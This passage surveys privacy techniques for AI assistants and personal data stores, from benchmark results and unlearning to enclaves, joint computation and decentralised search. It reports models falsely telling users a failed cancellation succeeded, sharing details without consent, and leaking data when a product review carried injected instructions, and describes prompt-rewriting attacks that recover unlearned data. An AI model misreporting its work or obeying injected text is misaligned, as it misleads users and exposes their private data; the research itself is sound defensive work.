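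Bonatti and colleagues outline three stages for this system, which they did not build. The first combines today's browser agents with a personal knowledge graph. Agents would then send requests to websites directly instead of looking at the screen, and later negotiate with each other. They also warn that a supermarket could learn about a customer's severe allergy and sell the information, raising the customer's life insurance premium. One open problem is when an agent should consult its user. Asking about everything would save the user little work, but an agent that never asks will eventually share something it shouldn't.

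### SovereignPA-Bench

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures how well 17 open-weight models handle this problem. The current version replaces an earlier one whose results no longer apply. Each test asks a model to complete a task on a simulated website, such as booking a flight or applying for an apartment. The model receives the user's standing instructions, a dated log of preferences and 12 invented personal details, including a Social Security number and a health condition. It should choose the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, share only what the service needs and ask before sharing two particular details. A scripted user answers its questions.

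The benchmark contains 192 situations from 16 areas of life. Each has a plain version and nine variants that each change one thing, such as adding an outdated preference to the log or a new requirement halfway through. This makes 1,920 booking tests. Another 288 tests involve cancelling a subscription. To succeed at a booking, a model must place the right order, share nothing unnecessary, obtain any consent it needs, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully what it did. The table shows results for some of the models on the 1,510 booking tests that Liu used for scoring.

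| Model | Success | Shared a detail without required consent | Asked when it had to | Unnecessary questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 2% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 9% | 70% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39% | 30% | 43% | 0.18 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 16% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2% | 34% | 6% | 1.45 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

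Models that asked more unnecessary questions tended to do worse. This is partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves, but the pattern remains when those models are excluded.

Outdated preferences caused little trouble. Adding one to the log raised the share of bookings that broke the user's current requirement from 19% to 21%. When the user added a requirement partway through, 54% of attempts found the new right answer, and overall success rose by 10 points because only one option still met every requirement. Models had more difficulty with uncertainty, asking the user in only 46% of cases when the log showed that the user was undecided and wanted to be consulted.

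The most common breach was failing to ask for consent. In the plain version, models submitted a detail without the required permission in 22% of attempts. In nearly all such cases across the benchmark, the service needed the detail, so the user would have agreed if asked.

A personal data store could prevent many of these breaches. Liu's models received all 12 details at the start, so only their judgment stopped them from sharing one. If the store held back Alice's passport number until she approved its release, an assistant that failed to ask her could not submit it. The simple program's perfect score also suggests that ordinary software should handle such checks where the rules are clear.

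A store still couldn't detect a model's false report about something that happened outside the store. In the cancellation tests, 440 attempts on websites that pressured the user to stay ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of these the model told the user that it had succeeded.

Liu tested only open-weight models, with their reasoning turned off or set low, so the leading commercial assistants might do much better. The tests were also simpler than real websites, with six options in plain text and explicit instructions about what to share. An assistant that had to infer what Alice considers private could do worse.

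### How a correct grant can still leak

Suppose Alice's store checks the assistant's token, applies the right rule and releases exactly the data the rule allows. The data can still reach someone she did not intend, because the assistant now decides what to do with it.

The assistant may disclose more than the task needs. In one of Liu's variants, the booking form had two extra fields marked "recommended" that the service did not require. The share of attempts that sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%, and the share that sent a sensitive one, such as a Social Security number, rose from 1.9% to 24%. Even without the extra fields, models occasionally disclosed the user's health condition, usually in a box for notes. Alice may have had a good reason to release each detail to the assistant, perhaps for a different task, but an access rule based only on which assistant requests the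 data cannot distinguish the two tasks.

Filtering what the model sees can reduce unnecessary sharing. Liu tested software that hid optional fields, reviews and advertising from two models. The rate of unnecessary sharing fell from 8.8% to 0.3% for one and from 9.9% to 2.9% for the other. Overall success rose by only 4 or 5 points because the filter did not address missing consent. Adding a checklist to the instructions raised success by 9 points for one model and 5 for the other.

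Someone can also extract a document by questioning an assistant repeatedly, even if it never hands over the file. Vizgirda and colleagues warn that somebody in Bob's position could prompt Alice's assistant many times and piece her notes together from the answers. Each answer might be harmless on its own and each request properly authorised. Alice's pod might not show anything unusual either, because a retrieval service working from its own copy could answer hundreds of questions after reading the notes once. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on assistants' memory succeeded up to 75% of the time.

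Limiting the number of questions would slow Bob down, and a log kept by the retrieval service could reveal the pattern in his questions. But Alice is safest assuming that anyone who can question the assistant freely can eventually learn whatever it can read. She should therefore give it access only to a folder of notes she would be willing to show Bob.

Finally, text that the assistant reads can contain instructions from a stranger. A model receives its user's request and a web page or email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. When Liu placed a request for two personal details in a product review, at least one of them reached the seller in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. The store treats the assistant's request for the data as legitimate, because it comes from the assistant Alice chose, with a valid token.

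Liu's filter stopped these attacks by removing all the reviews, but an assistant that answers Alice's email has to read what strangers write. The store can reduce the damage by releasing little private data while the assistant reads their messages, and by requiring her approval before releasing more.

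## What can be enforced once data has been read

A personal data store can refuse a request to read data, but once it allows access, it cannot control any copies. *Libertas* (Zhao, Goel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Uber drivers who want to calculate their average pay so they can negotiate better rates. Each driver keeps pay records in a pod. If they all let one colleague read the records and calculate the average, that colleague's application could publish the records, sell them or keep them for years. Usage rules would state how the drivers want their records used, and releasing less data would limit the damage, but neither prevents copying.

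### What revocation leaves behind

Revoking an access grant stops future reads, but data an agent has already read may survive in its logs, its backups, its memory of the user and any model its maker trained on the data.

Derived data is the hardest part to find. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveys 180 sources and follows one fact, a medical restriction, through an assistant that schedules appointments. The restriction can end up in a summary, revised instructions or a reusable procedure that the assistant wrote for itself. As with the chat memories discussed earlier, deleting the original record leaves these in place. In one experiment the survey covers, notes derived from a revoked entry still influenced the assistant's decisions after the entry was blocked.

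Some systems only make the assistant ignore a fact. Reglos, for example, adds a marker to the memory and instructs the model not to use what the user retracted, though summaries and backups may still contain it. Another system, SBU, follows the links between memories, removes those that came only from the deleted record, and retrains the model to give uninformative answers about it. In a test with public medical questions, searches for the deleted material always succeeded before this process and never succeeded afterward. However, SBU marks memories with several sources as invalid instead of removing them, and it can miss any memory whose origin the software failed to record.

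### Removing data from a trained model

The sure way to remove Alice's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers therefore work on unlearning, which adjusts an existing model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Unlearned models often do well on standard tests, but other people can frequently recover the information.

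Unlearned information can return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies usually compress a model before deploying it by storing each parameter in fewer bits, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, unlearning may change each parameter by about 0.000001, while a common 4-bit format rounds to steps of about 0.00084. Most parameters therefore round to the same value as before unlearning, and the compressed model is close to the model before unlearning. The paper cites a 2025 study that recovered up to 83% of the unlearned information.

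In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model of the same size. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits brought back unlearned content in models that had passed their checks at 16 bits. No method achieved strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression together.

Newer methods handle compression better. Khan and Sohel propose one that simulates the rounding during unlearning, and *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making every change large enough to survive the rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method still works after 4-bit compression. On a set of books, compression left the model's scores for remembering the text about the same or lower. On a set of news articles, compression partly reversed the unlearning. The score for reproducing the text rose by 4.7 points to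 5.8 out of 100, and the score for knowing the facts rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 out of 100.

Even if unlearning survives compression, someone who searches for the information may still recover it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovers private information from the scores that a model gives to possible next words, without further training or access to its internals. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes REBEL, in which one model keeps rewriting prompts until an unlearned model outputs the information that unlearning was meant to remove. REBEL succeeded against models that had scored well on the usual tests.

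Mathematical guarantees of removal exist, but Lin and colleagues note that the best-known one requires a much simpler kind of model, whose training has a single best solution. They also note that someone who can query the model before and after unlearning can compare the answers and more easily tell whose data the company removed. Alice may have a legal right to erasure, but in practice she should treat releasing data for training as permanent.

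### Audit logs

The easiest response is to log each request to the store, as evidence of who read what, and check the log later. *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (Spadea, Carta and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which every agent has its own WebID and signs its messages, so it can't easily deny a request afterwards. A dashboard in the pod translates the rules into ordinary language and shows the log. The paper does not report how much overhead logging adds or whether people notice anything wrong when they read the dashboard.

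A store's access log can deter a company that cares about its reputation, and it can narrow the search after a leak. If only one application ever read Alice's glucose readings and an insurer turns out to have them, she knows which application to investigate first. But the log only covers what happens at the store, so it can't show that the application emailed the readings to the insurer unless the application's operator also honestly logs what it does with them. Ibáñez and colleagues asked in 2023 how far technology could go in detecting violations and holding companies to account. It still can't go very far when the processing happens on the company's own computers.

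### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, makes it possible to check what a remote computer will do with the data before sending any. The process works as follows:

1. The processor loads a program into memory that the machine's operator cannot read.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer.
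3. Alice's software compares the fingerprint with that of a program she has approved. If they match, it sends the data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The program returns its result.

Running an approved program in a secure enclave can enforce a usage rule. If the program calculates a weekly average and saves nothing, the operator can't use it to send Alice's readings to an insurer. Somebody still has to read the program's code, because the fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Alice also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody finds a way around the protection. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by timing their operations and by tapping the connection to the memory chips.

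Apple and Google already use this kind of hardware to process some AI requests. It is harder to use for assistant memory, because a long history won't fit in an enclave and has to stay on an ordinary disk. Encrypting the disk hides the contents but not which records the enclave fetches. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opal* that this pattern reveals almost as much as the question itself, because the enclave fetches records that resemble the question. An operator might notice, for instance, that the enclave fetches the same records whenever Alice has a clinic appointment.

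### Opal, a private memory for assistants

Opal hides its pattern of disk accesses with oblivious RAM, a technique that makes every access look alike. Each access reads and writes a fixed number of encrypted blocks, whichever record the program needs, and the program moves the records around as it runs.

A good search would normally look up more records for some questions than for others, which would leak information. Opal avoids this by keeping a small knowledge graph inside the enclave that records people, dates, projects and source types but no message text. If Alice asks what Dr Lee said about her readings last Monday, a model in a second enclave picks out the person and the date, and the graph narrows the search to matching records. Whatever the question, Opal then fetches 200 candidates from the disk, ranks them, and fetches the ten best passages for the model to read.

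The team tested Opal on a year of invented personal data, including 49,000 emails and 121,000 messages. They compared it with the same system using an unencrypted disk, and with a system that loads the user's whole memory into the enclave for every request. Google's team says the latter is close to Google's design for private memory.

| | Opal | Unencrypted disk | Whole memory loaded each time |
|---|---|---|---|
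| Time to answer a question | 2.27 s | 2.02 s | 4.56 s |
| Time to store a new memory | 0.48 s | about 0.36 s | 6.53 s |
| Yearly computing and storage cost for a million users | $1.7 million | not reported | $32.1 million |

Opal costs about $3.68 per user per year, including model inference, so hiding the access pattern is affordable. Most of the waiting time comes from the language model.

Opal found passages containing the right answer for 57.3% of the questions, compared with 52.2% for Graphiti, the graph memory system discussed earlier, running without protection. Opal was 13 percentage points more accurate than a search by meaning alone. The 57.3% comes from a test with Google's models in an ordinary cloud service, while the times come from smaller open models inside enclaves. Accuracy was lower with the open models, so these results don't show that one setup can achieve both 57.3%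 and 2.27 seconds.

Opal's operator still learns when Alice uses the system and whether she is asking a question or storing something. Kaviani and colleagues also assume that nobody has broken into the enclave. Opal has no operation for deleting a single memory. Old records expire after about a year unless Alice keeps using them, and in a three-year test this lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 51.7%. Because the encryption keys come from a secret on Alice's own devices, she could probably make the whole memory unreadable by destroying that secret, but to forget one email this way she would have to lose everything else too. Kaviani and colleagues say that a major AI provider is considering Opal for a service with millions of users.

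### Searching encrypted data

Encrypted retrieval removes the need to trust a chip. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Alice's device turns each document into a list of numbers, encrypts the lists and uploads them. To search, it does the same with the question, and the server calculates which documents are closest to the question without being able to read either. Her device decrypts the results and passes the text to a language model.

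PRAG has two modes. In the first, the server does the whole search using approximate comparisons. In the second, Alice's device decrypts some intermediate results and tells the server where to look next. This is more accurate but requires many messages between the device and the server. Li and colleagues tested both modes on 100,000 samples from a trivia question dataset.

| | Server searches alone | Alice's device helps |
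|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 1.29 s | 7.91 s |
| Relevant results found (recall) | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Data sent per search | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |

The older encrypted systems in the comparison took between 166 and 4,107 seconds, so PRAG is much faster. But the server can still see which encrypted records a search visits, and simulated attackers used this to recover 34.7% of the links in the search index. Fake searches and regular re-encryption cut that to 1.1%, while making searches 28% slower and lowering recall to 71.9%. The 72.45% recall in the table was measured without the fake searches.

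The larger gap is that the language model needs readable text, so the AI provider sees every passage Alice's device selects. PRAG's prototype also used an OpenAI service to turn text into numbers, which would give OpenAI the documents before they are encrypted. A small model on Alice's device could do that step instead. Deletion is also incomplete, because PRAG marks a record as deleted but keeps it in the index to help guide searches. PRAG is useful if Alice trusts the AI provider more than the company that hosts her files, or if she runs the model herself.

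### Sending the question to the data

openPDS runs a service's code inside the store and lets only the answer leave. de Montjoye and colleagues call this method SafeAnswers and regard it as more practical than anonymising detailed records, because a short answer contains much less that a stranger could use to identify someone. Alice has to trust the host of her store, and somebody has to check that the code computes only what it should. Running a small program over one person's records takes little computing power, but Solid pods cannot run programs, so a Solid user would need a separate service to do it.

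A service can combine short answers to learn more than any one of them reveals. Suppose it may ask only yes-or-no questions about Alice's latest glucose reading, which could be any of 256 values from 0.1 to 25.6 mmol/L. If it asks whether the reading is above 12.8 and keeps halving the range, it learns the exact value after eight questions. The store therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer. The service can also keep the answers and use them as it likes.

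### Joint computation across many pods

Libertas solves the drivers' problem with secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. In a simplified example, one driver earns $18 an hour and splits the number into 45, −60 and 33, which add up to 18. Another earns $22 and splits it into 10, 50 and −38. Each of three computers receives one piece from each driver and adds up its pieces, giving 55, −10 and −5. These totals add up to 40, so the average is $20. In a real system, the pieces are random numbers from a fixed range, and one piece alone reveals nothing about the wage.

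Libertas adds two kinds of agent to Solid. An encryption agent reads a driver's pod and splits the data into pieces, so the driver must trust it completely. Computation agents receive the pieces, and the driver only has to trust that they won't all cooperate to reassemble the data, though some faster methods require most of them to be honest. Each driver lists acceptable agents in a file in the pod. Zhao, Goel and colleagues suggest choosing organisations with opposing interests, such as a transport authority, Uber and a drivers' union.

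If the drivers have no agent in common, the app can pick agents at random from everyone's lists and use a slower method that works as long as one agent is honest. The chance of picking only dishonest ones is

```
P = k/n × (k−1)/(n−1) × ... × (k−m+1)/(n−m+1)
```

where n is the number of agents on the lists, k is the number of dishonest ones and m is the number picked. With 3 dishonest agents out of 30 and 3 picked, the chance is 1 in 4,060. It rises quickly if an attacker can join with fake accounts and add agents to the lists.

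The main drawback is the time it takes. Zhao, Goel and colleagues used Libertas to create an artificial dataset with statistics similar to those of 10,000 real records. The calculation took 374.9 seconds when the records came from 10 people and 379.4 seconds when they came from 1,000. Letting the encryption agents sort the records first reduced this to 101.6 and 106.6 seconds. These times exclude setting up the connections, which took longer as more people joined and took up most of the time in the simple average-pay calculation. The agents also shared a fast network, which a union and a transport authority in different buildings would not.

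Combining joint computation with an enclave is faster than joint computation alone. Ramesh, Zhao and Goel (2023), in *Decentralised, Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, used joint computation only to add up the contributions and did the rest in an enclave. The whole task took under 500 seconds, against almost 3,000 for joint computation alone with 10 people. Both figures are for a method that tolerates a dishonest majority. The combined approach also requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer, but someone who broke into the enclave would find only the combined totals, which could still expose a person with a rare combination of characteristics.

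### Thirty noisy counts

Joint computation hides the inputs, but the result can give them away. The driver who earns $18 knows that the average of the two wages is $20, and can work out that the other driver earns $22. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the result. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if

```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]
```

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A smaller ε means that one person's record makes less difference to what anyone sees.

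Suppose researchers ask 1,000 stores each day whether the owner had a high glucose reading, and the true count is 240. One person can change the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε satisfies the definition. With ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the published count falls within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for many purposes. An attacker who knew everyone else's answers and thought Alice's was equally likely to be yes or no could be at most 52.5% sure of her answer after seeing the published count.

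The protection weakens if the researchers ask every day for a month. Under basic composition, the simplest way of adding up privacy losses, thirty queries at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 3. If Alice's answer is the same every day, the attacker could become up to 95% sure, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the count stays the same, averaging thirty answers reduces the typical error from about 14 to under 3.

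Keeping the monthly total at 0.1 would require ε of about 0.0033 per query and noise with a scale of 300, so the error could easily be as large as the count. Asking once and reusing the answer would be better, since reusing a noisy result causes no further loss of privacy, as Lin and colleagues note. Someone also has to track the total ε across all researchers, because two teams with ε = 3 each could combine their results. Spadea and colleagues' dashboard would show users how much of their privacy budget is left.

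Libertas adds the noise inside the joint computation, so no single party sees the true count. If each store added its own noise instead, nobody would have to trust an outside computer, but the typical error would grow from 14 to about 450. Either way, differential privacy suits statistics about many people and is little help to an assistant that has to know whether Alice's reading this morning was too high.

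### Federated learning over pods

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A server combines the changes and sends out the improved version. Spadea and colleagues propose running the training in a protected program next to each person's pod. The program would limit the size of each change and add noise to it before sending it, because a change can reveal something about the data used in training.

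A federated model trained to predict financial distress from a US survey had an F1 score of 42.2%, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on all the data in one place and an average of 33.3% for models trained on one state's data. On a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, the federated model scored 71.4% and the central one 74.1%. These results are good evidence that states could cooperate without pooling their records, but weaker evidence for pods, because one person has far less data than a state and the tests were run before the system was fully connected to Solid.

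The participants have to trust the server unless they hide the individual changes from it, for example by letting it see only their sum. Even then, if one person leaves between two rounds, comparing the sums may reveal that person's contribution. If Alice leaves, what the model has already learned from her stays in it, and removing it raises the same unlearning problems as before. Whoever has the finished model can also use it for purposes she never approved.

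### Running the model on the person's own device

If Alice's own computer runs the model, the AI provider receives no data to copy. She must still trust the makers of the device and the software, and any service the assistant contacts. For example, a clinic's booking system receives the appointment time the assistant chose.

HomeLLaMA, a smart-home assistant that Lin and colleagues describe, stores and updates each user's profile at home. It can send difficult requests to a cloud model, but only after disguising them and getting the user's approval. In a 25-day lab study with ten people, the local profile provided the personalisation.

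Keeping both the data and the model on Alice's own device mostly reduces quality and convenience. Small models can read less text at once, so Spadea and colleagues rank the triples in a personal knowledge graph and give the model only the most relevant ones. Kaviani and colleagues argue that personal data soon outgrows one device, that losing a phone could mean losing the assistant's memory, and that people want the same assistant on all their devices. Storing the data in the cloud and running the model at home would avoid many of these problems, if Alice trusts the host.

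### Which parts of control each method secures

The table covers the parts of control from the first section, except moving data to another service, which none of these methods makes easier. "No" means the method leaves that part to law or trust.

| Method | Seeing | Permitting | Limiting purpose | Revoking | Deleting | What still depends on law or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store's access rules alone | No | Yes | No | Future reads | Store's own copy | Everything a recipient does with its copy |
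| Audit log | Reads from the store | No | No | No | No | Honest reporting of later use |
| Trusted execution environment | Which program runs | Yes | If the program's code does so | Future runs | If the program saves nothing | The chip's maker, the code and uses of the result |
| SafeAnswers | Which questions services ask | Yes | Raw data only | Future questions | Raw data, not answers | The store's host and uses of the answers |
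| Joint computation (Libertas) | No | Yes | Raw data, if agents run only approved code | Future runs | Raw data, not results | The encryption agent, and no collusion among the others |
| Federated learning | Rounds joined | Yes | No | Future rounds | Raw data, not the model | The server and uses of the model |
| Model on own device | Local activity | Yes | Against the AI provider | Yes | Local copies | Device and software makers, and services the assistant contacts |
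| Opal | No | Keeps the operator out | If the enclave's code does so | Future requests | By expiry | The chip's maker and the enclave's code |
| Encrypted retrieval (PRAG) | No | Keeps the host out | No | No | Marks records only | The AI provider that reads the passages |
| Differential privacy | No | No | No | No | Limits one person's trace in results | Whoever adds the noise and counts the queries |

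## Searching and combining data across many stores

The Uber drivers in the Libertas example already knew whose pods to combine, but many services would have to find the right stores first. Suppose a medical researcher is looking for people with a rare condition to join a clinical trial. A single query would find them if one database held every patient's record, but if patients keep their own records, a program has to contact thousands of stores. Some will be offline or closed to the program, and others will record the same condition in a different format.

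### The cost of asking every store

Suppose the program searches 1,000 stores, contacting 50 at a time, and each store takes 200 milliseconds to answer a request. One request per store takes 20 rounds of 0.2 seconds, so the program waits about four seconds before it can rank any results. If it has to fetch a profile, then a folder listing and then a file from each store, the wait grows to 12 seconds. If each store is online 99% of the time, a typical search will miss about ten of the 1,000, and the researcher won't know whether those stores held a match.

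A search engine avoids the wait by copying documents in advance and building an index, which lists the documents that contain each word. It can then usually answer a query from the index alone in a fraction of a second. But a company that indexed private records this way would have to read all of them and keep much of their content, which personal data stores exist to prevent. *Evaluation of Link Traversal Query Execution over Decentralized Environments with Structural Assumptions* (Taelman and Verborgh, 2023) rules out such central collection on legal grounds.

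A federated query leaves the data in place. Software splits the query among several databases, each answers its part, and the software joins the answers. Taelman and Verborgh note that existing systems of this kind are designed for about ten large databases, all known in advance. Solid could have millions of small stores and has no central list of them. In addition, a standard Solid server returns files instead of answering queries.

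### Following links from store to store

Link traversal builds the list of sources during the search. Suppose Alice wants to see every message written by people whose messages she has liked:

1. The program finds Alice's store through her WebID.
2. It checks her type index, an optional file that records where each kind of data is, or goes through her folders one by one.
3. It reads her likes, which link to messages in other people's stores.
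4. From each message it goes to the author's profile and searches that person's store in the same way.

The program adds the triples from every file to a collection on its own computer and answers the question from that collection. The answer covers only the files the program could reach. Link traversal therefore suits a social network, where people link to each other, but it would not find the researcher's patients unless something linked to their stores.

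Taelman and Verborgh built SolidBench to measure how well queries across many pods work. It simulates a social network of 1,531 pods with about 158,000 files and 3.6 million triples. They set a two-minute limit for each query.

| Type of query | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discover, such as finding all posts by one person | 99% |
| Short, such as looking up details of one item | 44% |
| Complex | 0% |

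The discover queries took 12 seconds on average and needed about 2,550 requests, though half finished within 2.3 seconds. Older methods that follow links without using Solid's folders and type indexes scored at most 3% on them. The average was 3.3 seconds when each post had its own file, compared with 15.5 seconds when all of a person's posts shared one file.

These times leave out much of the work because SolidBench's server switches off logins and permission checks by default, so that experiments measure only the querying. With real stores, the program would also need a valid token for each server it visits. *Towards Querying in Decentralized Environments with Privacy-Preserving Aggregation* (2020) had already argued that query methods must handle different access policies.

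*Traveling with a Map* (Tam, Van Herwegen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the number of files the program has to open. A type index can show where some posts are, but it can't show that there are none elsewhere. In this design, each pod also publishes a short summary of what the files in each folder contain, so the program can skip irrelevant folders. On a SolidBench network of 1,528 pods, this cut the time for one type of query to as little as 13% of the time needed with the type index. It also allowed the program to answer a query that had always timed out before. Another type ran up to 2.8 times slower because the program read summaries it didn't need, but that query was very fast to begin with.

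The benefits remained when only some of the pods had summaries, which matters because stores would adopt them gradually. Even so, for eight of the ten query types that Tam and colleagues break down, more than 80% of the files the program opened were irrelevant. A public summary could also reveal private information, like the folder listings described earlier.

### ESPRESSO

*ESPRESSO* (Ragab, Savateev and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the British research project of the same name, describes an app that indexes a pod's text files in advance, with the owner's permission, and stores the index in the same pod. When a researcher enters a keyword, a network connecting the Solid servers sends it to a search program on each one. Each program searches the indexes of the pods on its server, and the network collects links to the matching files.

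The team tested this with 50 servers and about 475,000 pods, modelled on the medical practices of a large area. The pods held sample medical notes, and about a tenth of them were open to the researcher.

| Share of files containing the keyword | Matches | Search on one server | Passing on the query and collecting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,691 | 9.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 2% | 6,640 | 8.2 s | 0.4 s |
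| 0.2% | 625 | 8.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.1% | 319 | 8.2 s | 0.1 s |

At the speeds in the four-second example, one program would need more than half an hour to contact 475,000 stores, so searching on the servers saves a great deal of time. A rare word takes nearly as long as a common one because the program has to check every pod's index either way. The search times in the table come from the fastest server, which had eight processor cores. The other 49 had two, and the full search took longer than those times because it could not finish until the slowest server did. Most of the advantage would disappear if every patient ran a separate server instead of sharing a host with thousands of others.

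### An index can reveal what it helps to find

An index of someone's medical notes is nearly as sensitive as the notes. ESPRESSO's first version kept one large index in each pod, listing every word, the files that contained it and the people who could read each file. The search program downloaded all of this for every query.

The 2024 version has a small file for each word. To search for "fly", the program opens `f/l/y.ndx`, which lists the numbers of the files containing that word. It then opens a list of the files that the researcher may read and keeps the numbers that appear in both. The program reads much less data this way, but the list for each word still includes files the researcher may not read. Somebody who got into the index folder and found a file for "chemotherapy" would learn that the word appears in the stored documents without opening any of them.

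In *Implementation and Privacy Guarantees for Scalable Keyword Search on SOLID-based Decentralized Data*, Ragab, Ferooz and colleagues (2026) therefore give each authorised searcher a separate index, built only from files that person may read. If the word "diabetes" appears only in a file the searcher cannot read, a search for it returns nothing and gives no sign that the file exists. The summaries that direct a query to particular servers and pods may likewise contain only what the searcher could have learned from their own search results.

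The design has several weak points:

- The search program can read every searcher's index, so an attacker who took over its account could learn words from all the participating pods.
- The prototype doesn't update indexes automatically. If Alice withdraws the researcher's access, the old index keeps listing her words until someone rebuilds it, although her store would refuse to release the file.
- The indexes are in plain text, and the design relies on hosts to enforce the rules. It also assumes that searchers don't pool what they find.
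- Permitted results can still hint at what Alice has hidden, as her glucose readings did.

The paper also overstates the protection provided by Bloom filters, compact records that some summaries use to check whether a word is present. According to the paper, these prevent reliable negative answers, but a standard Bloom filter never gives a false "no", only a false "yes". Anyone who obtained a filter could therefore use it to rule out conditions with certainty.

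Word indexes are also easier to handle than graphs. *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination* (Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where Piero Bonatti warned that access control is harder for knowledge graphs than for ordinary databases. A graph has no fixed set of tables for rules to refer to, and software that draws inferences from it may reveal facts the owner has hidden.

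### Ranking with a partial view

A search engine ranks results partly by how rare each word is, since a match on "sarcoidosis" is better evidence of relevance than a match on "patient". An index limited to one searcher's files gives a poor estimate of a word's rarity. *Rethinking Information Retrieval in a re-decentralised Web* (Bahrani, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) supplements ESPRESSO's indexes with word counts for the whole collection and compares the results with those of a central index built only from the files each searcher could read.

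The best method searched five pods on each of five servers. Its score for the top five results, where 1 is a perfect match with the central index, was 0.915 when the searcher could read 5% of the data and 0.780 when the searcher could read all of it. On a measure covering the full list of results, it scored only 0.22 and 0.10. Twenty-five pods may be enough to answer a question, but a researcher looking for every suitable patient would miss most of them.

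Better ranking also conflicts with the privacy rule in the 2026 design. A count for the whole collection includes files that the searcher cannot read, so the rule would forbid showing it to them. Showing the count does little harm for common words. But if a rare diagnosis goes from zero files to one just after Alice's pod joins, searchers can tell from the count that the file is hers.

### Two descriptions of one appointment

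Finding the right files isn't enough if applications describe the same thing differently. A calendar app and a health app might store Alice's appointment like this:

```
ex:event1  a                 schema:Event ;
           schema:startDate  "2026-12-10T14:00" .

ex:visit7  a                 ical:Vevent ;
           ical:dtstart      "2026-12-10T14:00" .
```

A calendar app might describe events using Schema.org, a vocabulary common on websites, while a health app uses one based on a calendar file format. A program that asks for every `schema:Event` would then find only the calendar app's events. Some programs would miss data because they look for it at a fixed address. *What's in a Pod?* notes that some Solid apps expect contacts in a folder called `/contacts/`, although Solid does not require this.

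*Demonstrating Online Schema Alignment in Decentralized Knowledge Graphs Querying* (Tam, Colpaert and Taelman, 2026) solves the vocabulary problem with mapping rules, such as "`ical:dtstart` means the same as `schema:startDate`". Each pod publishes its own rules. When the program finds them during a search, it adds translated copies of that pod's triples to its collection. It doesn't apply one pod's rules to another pod, which limits the damage a mistaken or malicious rule can do. The person asking the question can add more rules.

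They tested this on a SolidBench network in which they had changed the vocabulary of some pods. Without the rules, a search for one user's posts returned incomplete results. With the rules, the search returned everything in 0.35 seconds. For two queries that were complete either way, the rules added 0.04 and 0.66 seconds. Another query timed out with or without them. Even with the rules, the program would still have to work out that `event1` and `visit7` are the same appointment.

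Translation therefore takes little work once the rules exist, but few pod owners would write them. Language models are an obvious candidate to write them, though the evidence so far is indirect. In the privacy-policy test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues' models matched kinds of data to a public vocabulary much more reliably than purposes. Calendar fields should be easier to match than either, because the model can compare sample values. A model has to write each rule only once. A person can check the rule and ordinary software can apply it to thousands of records, which is much safer than having a model translate every record separately.

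At the Dagstuhl seminar in January 2025, James Hendler recalled a 2001 article in which he, Berners-Lee and Ora Lassila imagined two people using software agents to arrange a parent's medical treatment across several websites. Domingue and colleagues report that Hendler said this was still impossible. Agents that operate websites have improved a great deal since the seminar, and one might now do much of the task with the family's logins. The family would still have no common way to query those sites or set rules for them.

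### Leaving the data with existing services

Baraku, Paraskakis and colleagues (2025) propose a way to search and combine personal data without moving it in *Personal Data Sovereignty through Federated Access and Policy Control*, a doctoral paper from the 2025 VLDB database conference. They object that Solid requires people to move their data out of organisations' systems, and that people cannot use a pod to see what those organisations still hold.

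In one design, a hospital or shop connects its database to a shared query layer and maps its tables to Schema.org. When Alice logs in and asks for her data, the layer translates her request into a query for each database, runs the queries in parallel, merges the answers and shows which organisation holds each item. This resembles the federated queries that Taelman and Verborgh considered unsuitable for Solid, but it is practical here because one person deals with perhaps dozens of organisations, and the layer has a list of them.

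Alice can then attach rules in ODRL, the policy language described earlier. The team added terms for AI training, so she can forbid it or allow it only with methods such as federated learning. She can also choose from four ready-made sets of rules, from "public" to "highly restricted", instead of writing every rule herself.

The prototype can find a person's data across several organisations, but the team has tested it only with invented data and on a moderate scale. Enforcement of the rules is unfinished, particularly for AI training. Its weaknesses differ from those of a pod:

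| | Personal data store | Query layer over existing services |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Someone has to copy the data into the store | Every organisation has to connect and map its database |
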